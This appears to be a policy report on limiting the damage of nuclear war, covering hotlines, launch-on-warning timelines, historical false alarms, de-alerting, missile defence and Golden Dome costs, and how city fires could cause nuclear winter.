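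Hotlines could encourage brinkmanship, because leaders may push a crisis further if they believe they can always call it off. A Chinese official could reasonably see a hotline as a seat belt for an American driver who keeps speeding along China's coast. Ruhl acknowledges that leaders may be less willing to cause a first nuclear explosion if they are unsure whether anyone could communicate afterward.

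In an illustration, Ruhl assumes a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, a one-in-five chance that such a war becomes all-out and kills a billion people, and a tougher hotline that prevents one in every thousand of those escalations. The hotline would then save about 2,000 lives a year on average, which would be very good value for tens of millions of dollars. But it would cut the expected harm from a nuclear war by about 0.1%, so under the break-even rule a 0.1% relative rise in the chance of war would cancel the benefit. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and Ruhl isn't certain that hotlines reduce escalation at all.

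Still, a CATALINK-style device seems unlikely to embolden anyone much. Leaders can already telephone each other in peacetime, and Trump once gave Kim Jong Un a direct number. The device would add a slow text line for the hours after those telephones stop working, and few leaders would risk a nuclear war because of that. The objection is stronger against ordinary crisis hotlines, which leaders can rely on while they are still deciding how far to escalate. But those hotlines can also prevent wars by clearing up false alarms before anyone fires.

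## Alert levels and the time leaders have to decide

An American president who hears that missiles are on the way may have only seven minutes to decide whether to fire back, because launch on warning requires giving the order before the missiles land. A wartime hotline message could take longer than that to get through, about ten minutes.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative traces the practice of keeping weapons on alert to both superpowers' fear of another surprise attack like those that had brought them into the Second World War. Launch on warning entered American war plans in the late 1970s, according to declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019). Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, thought it would make attacking American silos riskier for Moscow. He first had in mind launching only land-based missiles, but the Air Force command in charge of bombers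 and missiles persuaded him that the plan also needed bombers and submarines, which made the quick response very large.

### Two attacks, minute by minute

A former launch officer, Bruce Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, set out how the United States would respond to Russian land-based missiles:

| Minutes after Russia fires | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | American satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines |
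| 4 | Warning crews report how confident they are that the attack is real |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates while ground radars confirm the attack |
| 17 | The president gives the order and proves their identity with a code |
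| 18–22 | The Pentagon sends the order, and crews check it and set the missiles' targets |
| 22–27 | American ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |

This schedule has no slack, because the last American ICBM leaves as the first Russian warheads arrive. The president may also have less than seven minutes. Lewis estimates in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that working out whether the attack is real would leave the president two or three minutes at best. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites estimates of less than ten minutes for taking in the information, reviewing the options and deciding.

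Missiles from a nearby submarine could arrive much sooner. Blair's *De-alerting Strategic Forces* puts the flight times of incoming missiles at 12 to 30 minutes. In the table, the first ICBM leaves five minutes after the president's order, so if a submarine's missiles took 12 minutes, the president would have to decide by minute 7 to get even that one out in time. If officers called at minute 4 and the briefing took a minute, the president would have two minutes to think. The last ICBM leaves ten minutes after the order, so saving the whole force would require an order at minute 2, before the warning crews had reported anything.

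Missiles fired from submarines would take longer to reach the silos, which are in the middle of the continent, than to reach Washington, but an attack on Washington could kill the president before the silos were hit. Flat, low flight paths would shorten the time further. *Depressed trajectory SLBMs* (Gronlund and Wright, 1992) calculated that submarine missiles flown this way could arrive in about the time it takes to launch ICBMs. The CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) judged it more likely that Soviet submarines would move closer instead. Either way, the United States can't count on launching its ICBMs before a submarine attack lands.

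### From one alarm or explosion to a general exchange

A false alarm becomes a real war if the president launches missiles in response. By minute 27, as many as 400 American missiles would be on their way to Russia, and nobody could recall them. Russian sensors would then detect a real attack, and Russian leaders would face the same choice. If the president had waited until about minute 30, the absence of explosions would have shown that the alarm was false.

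In peacetime, officers can dismiss most alarms because a surprise attack is so unlikely. After one nuclear explosion, they can no longer assume that. Suppose the sensors catch 99% of real attacks and raise a false alarm in one hour out of 10,000, or about once a year. If the chance of an attack in a given hour is one in a million, an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. If a nuclear weapon has just gone off and leaders put the chance of another attack within the hour at 1 in 100, they would give the same alarm about a 99% chance of being real. If they had overestimated the danger and the true chance of another attack was 1 in 10,000, they would be just as sure, but the alarm would have only about a 50% chance of being real.

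The Soviet Union handled alarms differently, using a two-step procedure described in Podvig (2025), *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. After an alarm, the leaders could send a "preliminary command", which made a launch physically possible but didn't order one. The General Staff then waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, partly because geography prevented Soviet radars from detecting incoming missiles early enough to leave time for a decision. Gennady Khromov, a Soviet weapons official, wrote in notes published by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) that a launch order during an attack could follow only after the first explosions.

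Under this procedure, a false alarm alone was very unlikely to start a war, but a real explosion, even an accidental one, could have been taken as confirmation of an attack. Even then, the response was not automatic, and Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might have treated a single explosion as an accident and not retaliated.

It is unclear whether Russia still works this way. In its 2020 doctrine, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking, and a 2024 revision extended this to massive launches of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects that these statements are partly meant to keep attackers guessing, and that the basic procedure hasn't changed because the geography hasn't. Blair, however, believed that launch on warning had become central to Russian planning. If Podvig is right, a false alarm by itself is more dangerous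 in Washington than in Moscow, and Russia is more likely to overreact to a first explosion.

### Two false alarms and what stopped them

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and several more a few minutes later. The alarm apparently went automatically to the General Staff. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw no launch on the visual display. He also thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more missiles, and that the new system was unreliable. He reported a false alarm. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread signals in difficult light.

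Podvig thinks the usual account, that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, somewhat exaggerates the danger, because there is no evidence that the General Staff was preparing to act, and the most it would have sent was the preliminary command.

On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar detected a large scientific rocket that Norway had launched towards the North Pole. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar crew. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase during the incident. Podvig doubts this, because no disinterested source confirms the story and there is some evidence that officers showed Yeltsin a day later how the briefcase worked. No account suggests that anyone sent the preliminary command.

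People caught these false alarms partly because they distrusted the equipment, so more reliable sensors could make crews more likely to believe the next one. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on alert, and the crews at all but one recognised it as a mistake.

Past false alarms can't show how likely one is to start a war. Podvig and the National Security Archive together name five prominent ones, two in 1979 and one each in 1978, 1983 and 1995. Even if each had carried a 45% chance of war, there would have been about a one in twenty chance that all five passed harmlessly. If there were actually a hundred comparable alarms, the same reasoning would rule out only chances above about 3% each. The Soviet record is also incomplete, and none of these alarms came after a nuclear explosion, when officers would be far less sceptical.

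### Ways to add time

*De-alerting* means making weapons slower to launch. Blair's chapter compares several ways to do it but gives no costs, so the costs here are rough judgements based on the work involved.

| Measure | Time needed to reverse it | Likely cost | Can a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop plans for quick launch | Hours to reset targets, days to restore procedures | Very low: new plans and training | Hardly |
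| Switch missiles off in their silos and leave parts off submarines | About a day | Low: a visit to each silo | To a modest degree |
| Store warheads near their missiles | Days to weeks | Moderate: one to three years of work, plus inspections | Yes, with inspectors |
| Move warheads to central depots | Weeks to months | High: four to six years of work and protected storage | Yes, but the count must be exact |

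Ending plans to launch on warning would remove the seven-minute deadline. Dvorkin (2015), in *Stabilizing Decisions*, proposed that the American and Russian presidents give up launch on warning together and stop practising it in exercises. Each country might notice that the other had stopped the exercises, but it couldn't check whether the other's secret war plan still included launch on warning.

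In 1994 the United States and Russia promised not to aim their missiles at each other, so that one fired by accident would land in the ocean, according to UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute. But in Blair's timeline, launch crews have only a couple of minutes to check an order, set the targets and fire, so this purely procedural step adds almost no delay.

Several American leaders have doubted launch on warning without ending it. In 1979 William Odom, a White House official, advised cancelling the option because the sensors weren't good enough and the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. George W. Bush criticised high alert as a candidate, and Barack Obama asked for a smaller role for quick launch, but neither changed the posture. The option appealed partly because it created uncertainty. President Reagan's directive on the subject said the United States would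 not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but should leave Soviet planners unsure what it would do.

*Physical delays* are harder to reverse in a panic. A safety switch inside each Minuteman silo can cut the missile off from outside launch signals, and someone would have to return to the silo to undo this. Submarines could go on patrol without certain electronic parts on their launch tubes. *NEW REPORT*, from Global Zero, a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, proposes that submarines should need 24 to 72 hours to get ready to fire.

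*Separating warheads from missiles* adds the most time. In Blair's version, half the silos would hold unarmed missiles and the neighbouring silos would hold their warheads. Submarines would divide their missile tubes in a similar way. Each country would keep about 500 warheads spread out this way. Separation is already normal in India and Pakistan. By SIPRI's count, all of Pakistan's warheads and nearly all of India's are in storage.

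Central depots would be much riskier. If one side concentrated its warheads in a few places, a rival could destroy most of those warheads with a handful of weapons it had secretly kept. Blair therefore wanted all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to take part, and inspectors to account for every warhead, which no existing inspections do.

### Warning systems that also serve a conventional war

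More decision time helps less if a conventional attack disables the sensors that leaders rely on. Many satellites, radars and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, which Acton, Zhao and Li (2018) call entanglement in *Reducing the Risks of Nuclear Entanglement*. The satellites that warn the United States of a nuclear attack also help its defences intercept conventional missiles. China might attack them during a war over Taiwan so that its conventional missiles could get through. The United States could mistake this for preparation for a nuclear strike, or decide to attack China's nuclear forces while it still could. If the United States destroyed Russian warning satellites, Russia might begin its launch sequence in case it lost its radars next.

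The direct remedy is to give nuclear forces their own warning and command systems, based away from likely conventional targets. This is probably the most expensive measure here because it would require new satellites, radars and bases, and Acton and colleagues expect the cost to be a serious barrier for Russia. China may not want to separate its nuclear and conventional forces at all, because an enemy who fears hitting nuclear missiles by mistake may not attack the conventional ones.

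Some partial remedies would cost less. Military planners could leave shared systems off their target lists, but a rival could not verify this before a war. Acton and colleagues also suggest that Russia and the United States ban the testing and deployment of dedicated anti-satellite weapons. Other countries could detect many violations, because a test that destroys a satellite leaves debris in orbit. The ban would not cover missile defence interceptors, which could also attack satellites.

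### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, a government examines its own nuclear forces for weaknesses that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use, and fixes them. Reviewers might check whether one faulty computer could raise an alarm in several command centres, or whether an intruder could alter what officers see. The review mainly takes staff time, though repairs may be expensive. Outsiders can't check the findings, which are secret for good reason, but a country that finds and fixes a fault in its own warning system is still safer, whatever its rivals do.

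Americans and Chinese have discussed such reviews in three unofficial meetings, the latest in Beijing on 9 and 10 November 2026. NTI organised the Beijing meeting with the Grandview Institution, a Chinese think tank, and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. Former senior American officials, Chinese experts and former Chinese officials worked on principles for conducting reviews and compared views on the risks AI might bring. They took part in a personal capacity, so neither government has promised a review. Still, a review would require much less of Beijing than inspections or limits on its arsenal would.

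### Would lower alert make a crisis worse?

Critics of de-alerting argue that weapons that take longer to launch are easier to destroy. In *The Need for Nuclear Alerts* (2015), Deaile and Mauroni, both from a US Air Force research centre, calculated that an enemy needed more than 500 weapons to destroy the 450 silos of the time and their control centres. They argued that if those missiles were offline and submarine warheads were removed, an enemy could cripple American nuclear forces by hitting three bomber bases and two submarine bases.

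This is a good argument against central depots but a much weaker one against the other measures. An ICBM with its safety switch on could fire the next day, so an attacker would still have to destroy it and need the 500 weapons. Dropping launch on warning would leave every missile as ready as before.

Submarines also give the United States less need to launch quickly. In Blair's timeline, they start firing only after Russian warheads have landed. An attack that destroyed every American ICBM would eliminate 400 of about 1,770 deployed warheads. Deaile and Mauroni reply that relying on submarines concentrates the risk, because an enemy might learn to track them. That would be a strong reason to keep other forces that can survive an attack, but missiles that have to be launched within half an hour are a poor substitute. The submarine argument is weaker for Russia, whose forces Blair thought vulnerable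 to a surprise attack. He suggested that the United States be the first to make its missiles slower to launch, since that would give Moscow less to fear.

The other argument is that in a crisis each side might hurry to put its weapons back on alert, see the other doing the same, and be tempted to strike if it finished first. Some participants in the Carnegie workshops expected an adversary to alert its nuclear forces before 100 people had died, so this race could start early. Kristensen, in *New Report*, answers that current plans already raise alert levels in a crisis, and that a race lasting three months is far better than one lasting three hours. A slower race leaves time to negotiate, but the country that finishes first still has a temporary advantage. Dispersing warheads would reduce that advantage, because the faster country couldn't destroy them all.

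Deaile and Mauroni also say that no president has to decide within minutes, because a president in doubt can wait for clear evidence. If so, the United States would lose little by giving up the plan to fire early. The remaining argument for the plan is Reagan's, that an enemy's uncertainty helps deter an attack. That benefit seems small next to the danger of launching by mistake, since submarines already make retaliation nearly certain.

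### Human control

Governments have found it easier to promise that a person will make the launch decision than to give that person more time to make it. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments readily reject the idea of letting an algorithm launch a weapon but have not formally committed to ruling it out.

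In July 2026 more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, nuclear experts and staff of AI companies, met under Vatican auspices and adopted the Rome Declaration. The declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), says an automated system should never make the final launch decision. It calls for a treaty against "reckless" use of AI in nuclear command systems but doesn't define "reckless". It also asks nuclear-armed states to carry out fail-safe reviews, lower alert levels, extend decision time and move away from launch on warning. The declaration does not bind governments. Among proposals of this kind, according to UNIDIR, nuclear powers most often propose not aiming weapons at one another, while countries without nuclear weapons more often ask for lower alert levels.

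A president with seven minutes to decide could satisfy the Biden–Xi statement by approving whatever a computer recommended. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) therefore argues that leaders must know which assessments came from AI, be able to question them, and have the authority and time to disregard them. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants Washington and Beijing to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they don't use the same words for different degrees of automation.

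In the 1980s, Soviet planners discussed a system that would order retaliation automatically if an attack killed the leadership. The idea never won enough support, and Podvig reports that the system never operated automatically. The planners kept a person involved in the decision and protected backup command posts so that someone could still order retaliation after the first warheads had landed.

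## Destroying or intercepting the other side's weapons

Unlike limits on fighting, hotlines and lower alert levels, damage limitation needs no cooperation from the enemy. A country destroys as many enemy weapons as it can before launch (counterforce) and tries to shoot down the rest (missile defence). This is the most expensive way to reduce the severity of a nuclear war. It is also the most likely to change the other side's behaviour, because it removes weapons that the enemy was counting on for retaliation.

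### Why some weapons escape a first strike

A missile silo is a deep concrete tube with a heavy lid, and a warhead has to explode close by to destroy the missile inside. Some warheads will miss, and some of the missiles carrying them will break down, so American planners are generally thought to assign two warheads to each silo, as Acton and Panda (2026) explain in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*. If each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its silo, and the failures are unrelated, one warhead per silo would destroy 80% of the silos, two would destroy 96% and three would destroy 99%. The third warhead adds only 3 percentage points, so planners have little reason to go beyond two.

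At two warheads per silo, the United States needs 200 more warheads for every hundred silos China builds, and China is building hundreds. Some may be empty, but a planner who can't tell which ones has to target them all.

Missile submarines are harder to target than silos because they move and can be anywhere in a large stretch of ocean. Attack submarines can try to follow them, but would have to follow every enemy missile submarine on patrol and sink them all at about the same time.

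Missiles on trucks are easier to find than submarines, though experts disagree about how much easier. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that nuclear arsenals are becoming much harder to protect, and use North Korea as their main case. In *Optimal Deterrence*, a 2025 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Acton replies that a North Korean crew could park under a bridge, in a tunnel or beneath camouflage, and move to another shelter when no satellite or drone was overhead. After a few moves, the Americans would no longer know where the missile was. Lieber and Press say their conclusions don't apply directly to Russia or China, which have more territory, more weapons and better defences.

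Even missiles in silos can escape destruction if their crews launch them on warning of an attack. Russia has long been able to do this, and the Pentagon thinks China soon will be. A counterforce strike is therefore most effective when it comes first and by surprise. Many of the silos hit by a retaliatory strike may already be empty.

### How interceptors work

An American ground-based interceptor is a large rocket that carries a small vehicle with its own sensors and thrusters. The vehicle, which has no explosive, steers into the warhead's path, and the collision destroys both. This happens while the warhead is coasting through space, the longest part of its flight. But space has no air to slow light objects, so a balloon shaped like a warhead follows the same path as a real warhead, and the interceptor may hit the balloon instead.

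Acton and Panda say the United States has historically had to fire several interceptors to be reasonably sure of destroying one warhead. The reasoning is the same as for silos, but the odds are probably worse. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of a hit, two will stop 75% of warheads, three 88% and four 94%. Even with four interceptors per warhead, the chance of stopping all ten warheads in a group is about 52%. Extra shots help this much only if the failures are unrelated, and a decoy that fools the first interceptor will probably fool the next three.

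A *thin* defence is one that could stop a few missiles, and a *thick* one could stop a full attack by a great power. Two physicists, Lamb and Grego, estimate how large the smaller attacks might be in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026). The last two columns below assume four interceptors for each warhead, each with a 50% chance of hitting it. The figure of two warheads per North Korean missile is also an assumption.

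| Attack | Missiles | Warheads | Interceptors needed | Warheads that get through, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One missile fired by accident | 1 | 5–10 | 20–40 | Fewer than 1 |
| Everything North Korea may soon have | 20 | 40 | 160 | 2 or 3 |
| Limited Russian or Chinese strike, meant to coerce | 12 | 60 | 240 | About 4 |
| Unauthorised attack by one Russian submarine | 16 | About 100 | 400 | About 6 |

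A single stray missile could use up 40 interceptors, and the United States has only a few dozen ground-based ones. The 50% figure may also be too high. Lamb and Grego write that the country has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seventy years without demonstrating that it could stop even one warhead under the conditions of a real nuclear attack.

### A large attack, step by step

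Suppose Russia is about to fire 1,500 warheads at the United States, and the United States strikes first, destroying half of them on the ground. Russia launches the other 750. The United States has 640 interceptors, far more than today, and fires four at each of 160 warheads. It stops 150 of them, a fifth of those in flight.

| Stage | Warheads |
|---|---|
| Russia is ready to fire | 1,500 |
| The American strike destroys half on the ground | −750 |
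| Interceptors stop a fifth of the rest | −150 |
| Warheads that arrive | 600 |

Together, the strike and the interceptors stop 60% of the warheads, but they would prevent a smaller share of the deaths. Russia could aim its surviving warheads at the most valuable targets, and the first hundred warheads to hit large cities would kill far more people than the last hundred. If deaths rose with the square root of the number of warheads, for example, deaths would fall by 37%. By the break-even rule, a 58% rise in the chance of such a war would cancel that benefit.

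Russia could also build more weapons to restore the damage it could do. To get 1,500 warheads through again, it would need 900 more warheads if it put them on submarines that stayed hidden, because the United States would have no interceptors left to fire at them. If it put them in silos, it would need 1,800, because an American strike would destroy half. To stop the extra 900 from submarines, the United States would need another 3,840 interceptors, more than four for each warhead. Acton and Panda add that a warhead costs far less than the interceptors needed to stop it.

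The same American forces would achieve more against a smaller arsenal. If China could fire 600 warheads, the strike would destroy 300 and the interceptors would stop 150, so the number arriving would fall by three-quarters, to 150.

### The case for damage limitation

Some supporters of counterforce accept that it can't make a nuclear war tolerable. According to Acton, a study group convened by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, conceded in 2023 that the United States would probably still suffer unacceptable death and destruction, but saw moral value in saving some lives "even amidst catastrophe". This argument is serious because, in the example, 900 warheads never arrive, and many of them could each have destroyed a large part of a city.

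Damage limitation may also make American promises more credible. The United States has promised to defend more than thirty allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Acton and Panda explain the reasoning using Estonia, whose government, on this view, will believe the promise only if Washington thinks the United States could survive the resulting war. Acton answers that owning a weapon doesn't show that a president would use it to defend an ally, and that new weapons reassure allies only for a while.

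The argument is also weak in the worked example, because a president who expected 600 warheads instead of 1,500 would hardly be more willing to risk American cities for Estonia. It is much stronger for South Korea, if the United States could reduce a North Korean attack from 40 warheads to two or three.

The strongest argument is for a thin defence, which doesn't require attacking anyone's missiles. If a crew fires a missile by mistake, a hotline message can only explain it, but an interceptor might destroy it. If the missile carried five warheads, the chance of stopping them all would be 72% under the assumptions above. A president who thought the defence might work would also have less reason to retaliate before the missile landed.

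### Acton's case against it

Acton argues that damage limitation could never reduce the destruction enough for a president to find a nuclear war significantly more acceptable. The worked example assumes that the United States destroys half of Russia's warheads on the ground, which is a more favorable assumption than he would make. If Russian crews launched on warning, they would launch all 1,500 warheads. The interceptors would still stop 150, and the other 1,350 would arrive.

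Those numbers also give Russia a reason to fire first. If its leaders believe an American strike is coming, they can get 1,350 warheads through by firing at once, but only 600 by waiting. Acton regards a full Russian first strike as the most extreme possibility, and thinks China doesn't yet have the forces for one. He thinks either country is more likely to use a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping. Either might also send its mobile missiles out of their bases, or let junior commanders fire if the leaders were dead. Both steps protect the weapons, but American officers could mistake the first for preparation for an attack, and the second makes an unauthorised launch more likely.

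*Limited* counterforce strikes seem especially risky because the enemy might think a full disarming attack had begun. The Livermore group admitted this but endorsed such strikes. Acton takes the group to mean attacks on, for example, a handful of Russian silos.

The experimental war game *Hacking Nuclear Stability* gives some evidence against Acton on this point, because teams that knew their own command system might be vulnerable did not rush to strike first. Vulnerable missile silos are a different kind of weakness, so this is only a small reason to doubt his argument. A leader who fires first also guarantees retaliation from American submarines, so the pressure to strike first should matter mainly when war already seems unavoidable.

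The third objection is that counterforce leads to an arms race. American planners who want to be able to attack the Russian and Chinese arsenals at the same time need a larger force than either country has. Moscow and Beijing would each see that force as a bid for superiority and build more weapons, and American planners would then need two more warheads for every new silo. Missile defence adds to the pressure to build, because both governments worry that interceptors could shoot down any missiles that survived an American strike.

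In the worked example, China could more than double the number of warheads that get through by building two-thirds more. It gets 150 of its 600 warheads through, but with 1,000, about what the Pentagon expects it to have by 2030, it would get 350 through if the American strike still destroyed half. Russia has less need to respond, since 600 arriving warheads would deter almost anyone, but the Kremlin has already threatened to enlarge its arsenal because of Golden Dome, the missile defence system that President Trump wants.

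There is some historical support for this. In 2018 Russia revealed new weapons designed to evade American missile defences. Partly in response, the United States put low-yield warheads on some submarine missiles and began work on a nuclear cruise missile. China had a little over 200 warheads in 2019 and has about three times as many now. But the increase doesn't show that American counterforce caused China's build-up, and supporters of counterforce can reasonably say that China might have built the weapons anyway. Acton and Panda describe both schools of thought but don't choose between them, because there is so little evidence from real crises.

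They are more definite that the United States is badly placed for an arms race. Acton estimates that it could deploy about 1,000 more warheads fairly soon, mostly from storage, but that further large increases would probably have to wait until at least the early 2040s. Two sites are supposed to make 80 plutonium pits (the cores of new warheads) a year, but one is still under construction and the other has recently made fewer than ten a year. The Congressional Budget Office projects that modernising the arsenal will cost $946 billion through 2034, for a force of roughly the present size. The United States would want much of that force for deterrence anyway, so damage limitation accounts for only part of the cost.

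Acton wants the United States to stop targeting nuclear forces, their command systems and enemy leaders. A less drastic option would be to keep counterforce targeting against one great power, probably Russia, and plan something more modest for the other. The Pentagon's new strategy review also reportedly gives damage limitation less weight, which seems inconsistent with plans for the Golden Dome missile defense system.

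### Golden Dome in December 2026

Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for protection against missile attacks of every kind, including those by Russia and China. That would be a thick defence, but officials have since described a much thinner plan. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome programme, said its priority was "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders. The plan's first stage, due in 2028, would connect existing systems. The second, due in 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

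Most of the controversy concerns interceptors in orbit. They would hit a missile during the three to five minutes its engines burn, before it releases its warheads and decoys, so one hit could destroy up to ten warheads. But an interceptor has to be close to the launch site to arrive in time, and interceptors in low orbit keep moving around the Earth, so most of them are too far away at any moment.

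The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for the US Congress, calculated in May 2026 what it would take to shoot down missiles from orbit. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* quotes the calculation at length. Firing two interceptors at each of ten missiles launched together requires 20 satellites within reach. Keeping 20 within reach requires 7,800 in orbit, or 780 for each missile. Each satellite costs about $22 million and lasts about five years before the thin air at that height brings it down, so the United States would need some 30,000 over 20 years. This layer of the defense would cost $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each missile it could engage at once. Even that may be optimistic. *There’s Not Enough Money in the World for Trump’s Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an American Physical Society figure of at least 1,600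 interceptors for one modern solid-fuel missile, about twice CBO's ratio.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that CBO's whole system would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years and include three ground sites with 60 interceptors each. If four were fired at each warhead, those 180 interceptors would be enough for 45 warheads. CBO concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm the system with the missiles they already have. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has published an estimate of $3.6 trillion over the same period.

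Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years and says outsiders have misunderstood the design, but they have had little chance to understand it. CBO got its first briefing five days before a Senate hearing on 29 September (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*). At the hearing, Senator Angus King asked "who is protected and who isn't?" The official figure and CBO's cover different periods and probably different systems, and CBO suspects that other Pentagon budgets would pay for some of the interceptors. If the real aim is to protect leaders and stop a North Korean attack, the programme might need far less than CBO assumed, but it would then fall far short of the executive order.

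Testing is at an early stage. The first large tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Twelve companies competing to build the orbital interceptors have passed the first of four milestones, which involved ground tests. For the second, they must launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space, and each team that succeeds will earn $126 million. The Arms Control Association expects these flights to begin in 2027, while The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026) gives 2028 for an initial test. Novelly's *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (2026) reported that a new ground-based interceptor had passed two tests by August, after motor problems delayed it by 18 months.

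Money is the more immediate problem. Congress gave the programme about $24 billion in 2025. According to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), the Pentagon requested $17.5 billion for the 2027 fiscal year, but only $398 million through the ordinary budget. The other $17.1 billion depended on a special bill that Republicans could pass alone, and in September their Senate leader, John Thune, indicated the money was unlikely to come. In November the senators who write the defence budget proposed adding $9.4 billion to the $398 million and asked for an independent cost estimate.

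China may be developing orbital interceptors too. In October 2026 a Chinese satellite, Shiyan-33, fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to three people cited by The Straits Times. It is unclear whether the projectile hit. *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (Novelly, 2026) reported that LeoLabs, a company that tracks satellites, said it had too little evidence to link the satellite's movements to a test. A working Chinese shield would need thousands of interceptors, for the same reasons as an American one.

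A much smaller number could still threaten satellites, including those that warn of nuclear attack. American officials already see the Chinese weapon as such a threat, and Russian and Chinese officials have the same reason to fear Golden Dome.

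## Choosing targets and arsenals to avoid nuclear winter

The harm done by a warhead that gets past every counterforce strike and interceptor depends on where it explodes. Over a missile silo on open plains, it burns mostly grass and crops, but over a city it can start a fire that lifts soot too high for rain to wash out. Enough of these fires might cause a nuclear winter, which would also harm countries that took no part in the war. Governments could reduce this danger by choosing different targets or owning fewer weapons. How much that would help depends on how much soot burning cities would produce and how high it would rise, which scientists have argued about since the 1980s.

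### From explosion to cooling

The fullest recent review of the evidence is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which a committee of scientists wrote at the request of the US Congress. The committee traced the steps from explosion to cooling and the effects that follow, and stressed that each step adds to the uncertainty from earlier ones.

A weapon that explodes in the lower atmosphere releases about 35% of its energy as heat and 50% as blast. The heat arrives first and can ignite things kilometres away. The blast wave then puts out some of these fires and starts others by breaking gas lines and damaging equipment. It also knocks down buildings, which may bury wood and plastic under concrete and keep them from burning. The combined effect on fires is uncertain. The fire at Nagasaki covered about a quarter of the area of the Hiroshima fire, perhaps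 because hills blocked some of the heat and there was less to burn.

The kind of fire that follows is also uncertain. In a *firestorm*, many fires merge under one column of rising hot air, which pulls in wind from all sides, and nearly everything inside burns. In a *conflagration*, the wind drives a front of flame across the city, and scientists have usually assumed that the smoke stays lower. By a rule of thumb from the 1960s, a firestorm needs about 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the buildings alight at once, little wind, and a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres. The National Academies committee knew of no climate study that had applied this rule. Most such studies assume that every explosion causes a mass fire, which the committee thinks unlikely. In the 1979 study on Atomic Archive, the Office of Technology Assessment noted that some experts thought American and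 Soviet cities held too little fuel for firestorms.

The amount of soot is a product of four numbers:

soot = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per kilogram burned

Hiroshima's firestorm covered about 12 square kilometres. The other three numbers are much less certain, as two calculations for a hundred fires of that size show:

| | High assumptions | Low assumptions |
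|---|---|---|
| Area burned by each bomb | 12 km² | 12 km² |
| Fuel per square metre | 165 kg | 10 kg |
| Share that burns | 100% | 50% |
| Soot per kilogram burned | 20 g | 7.7 g |
| Soot from one bomb | 39,600 tonnes | 460 tonnes |
| Soot from a hundred bombs | 4 million tonnes | 0.05 million tonnes |

The totals for the same bombs differ by a factor of more than eighty. The high column follows Brian Toon of the University of Colorado, Alan Robock of Rutgers University and their colleagues. They estimate 11 tonnes of fuel per person, so a district with 15,000 people per square kilometre would hold 165 kilograms per square metre. In the low column, 7.7 grams is an average for burning buildings, and 10 kilograms is roughly what a Los Alamos team assumed for its simulations. A survey of American cities found 14 to 21 kilograms per square metre, while estimates for wartime Hamburg are around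 150 or higher.

The height that smoke reaches matters as much as the amount of it. Rain and contact with the ground remove most smoke from the lower atmosphere within about a week. No rain falls in the stratosphere, which begins 7 to 18 kilometres up, depending on latitude. Soot there absorbs sunlight, heats the air around it and rises further. A hot fire in damp, still air sends smoke highest, because water vapour gives off heat as it condenses. In one set of simulations described by the National Academies, smoke that rose only 2 to 4 kilometres had a negligible effect on the climate.

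Some smoke from the Australian wildfires of 2019–2020 climbed from 14 to 30 kilometres in about three months, which confirms that sunlight can lift smoke. Only about a quarter of the smoke reached the stratosphere, though the margin of error is nearly as large as the estimate. Only about 2.5% of the smoke was black soot, whereas several models of nuclear war have assumed pure soot, which would rise faster and stay up longer. Smoke from burning buildings is much blacker than forest smoke, but nobody has measured it in a burning modern city.

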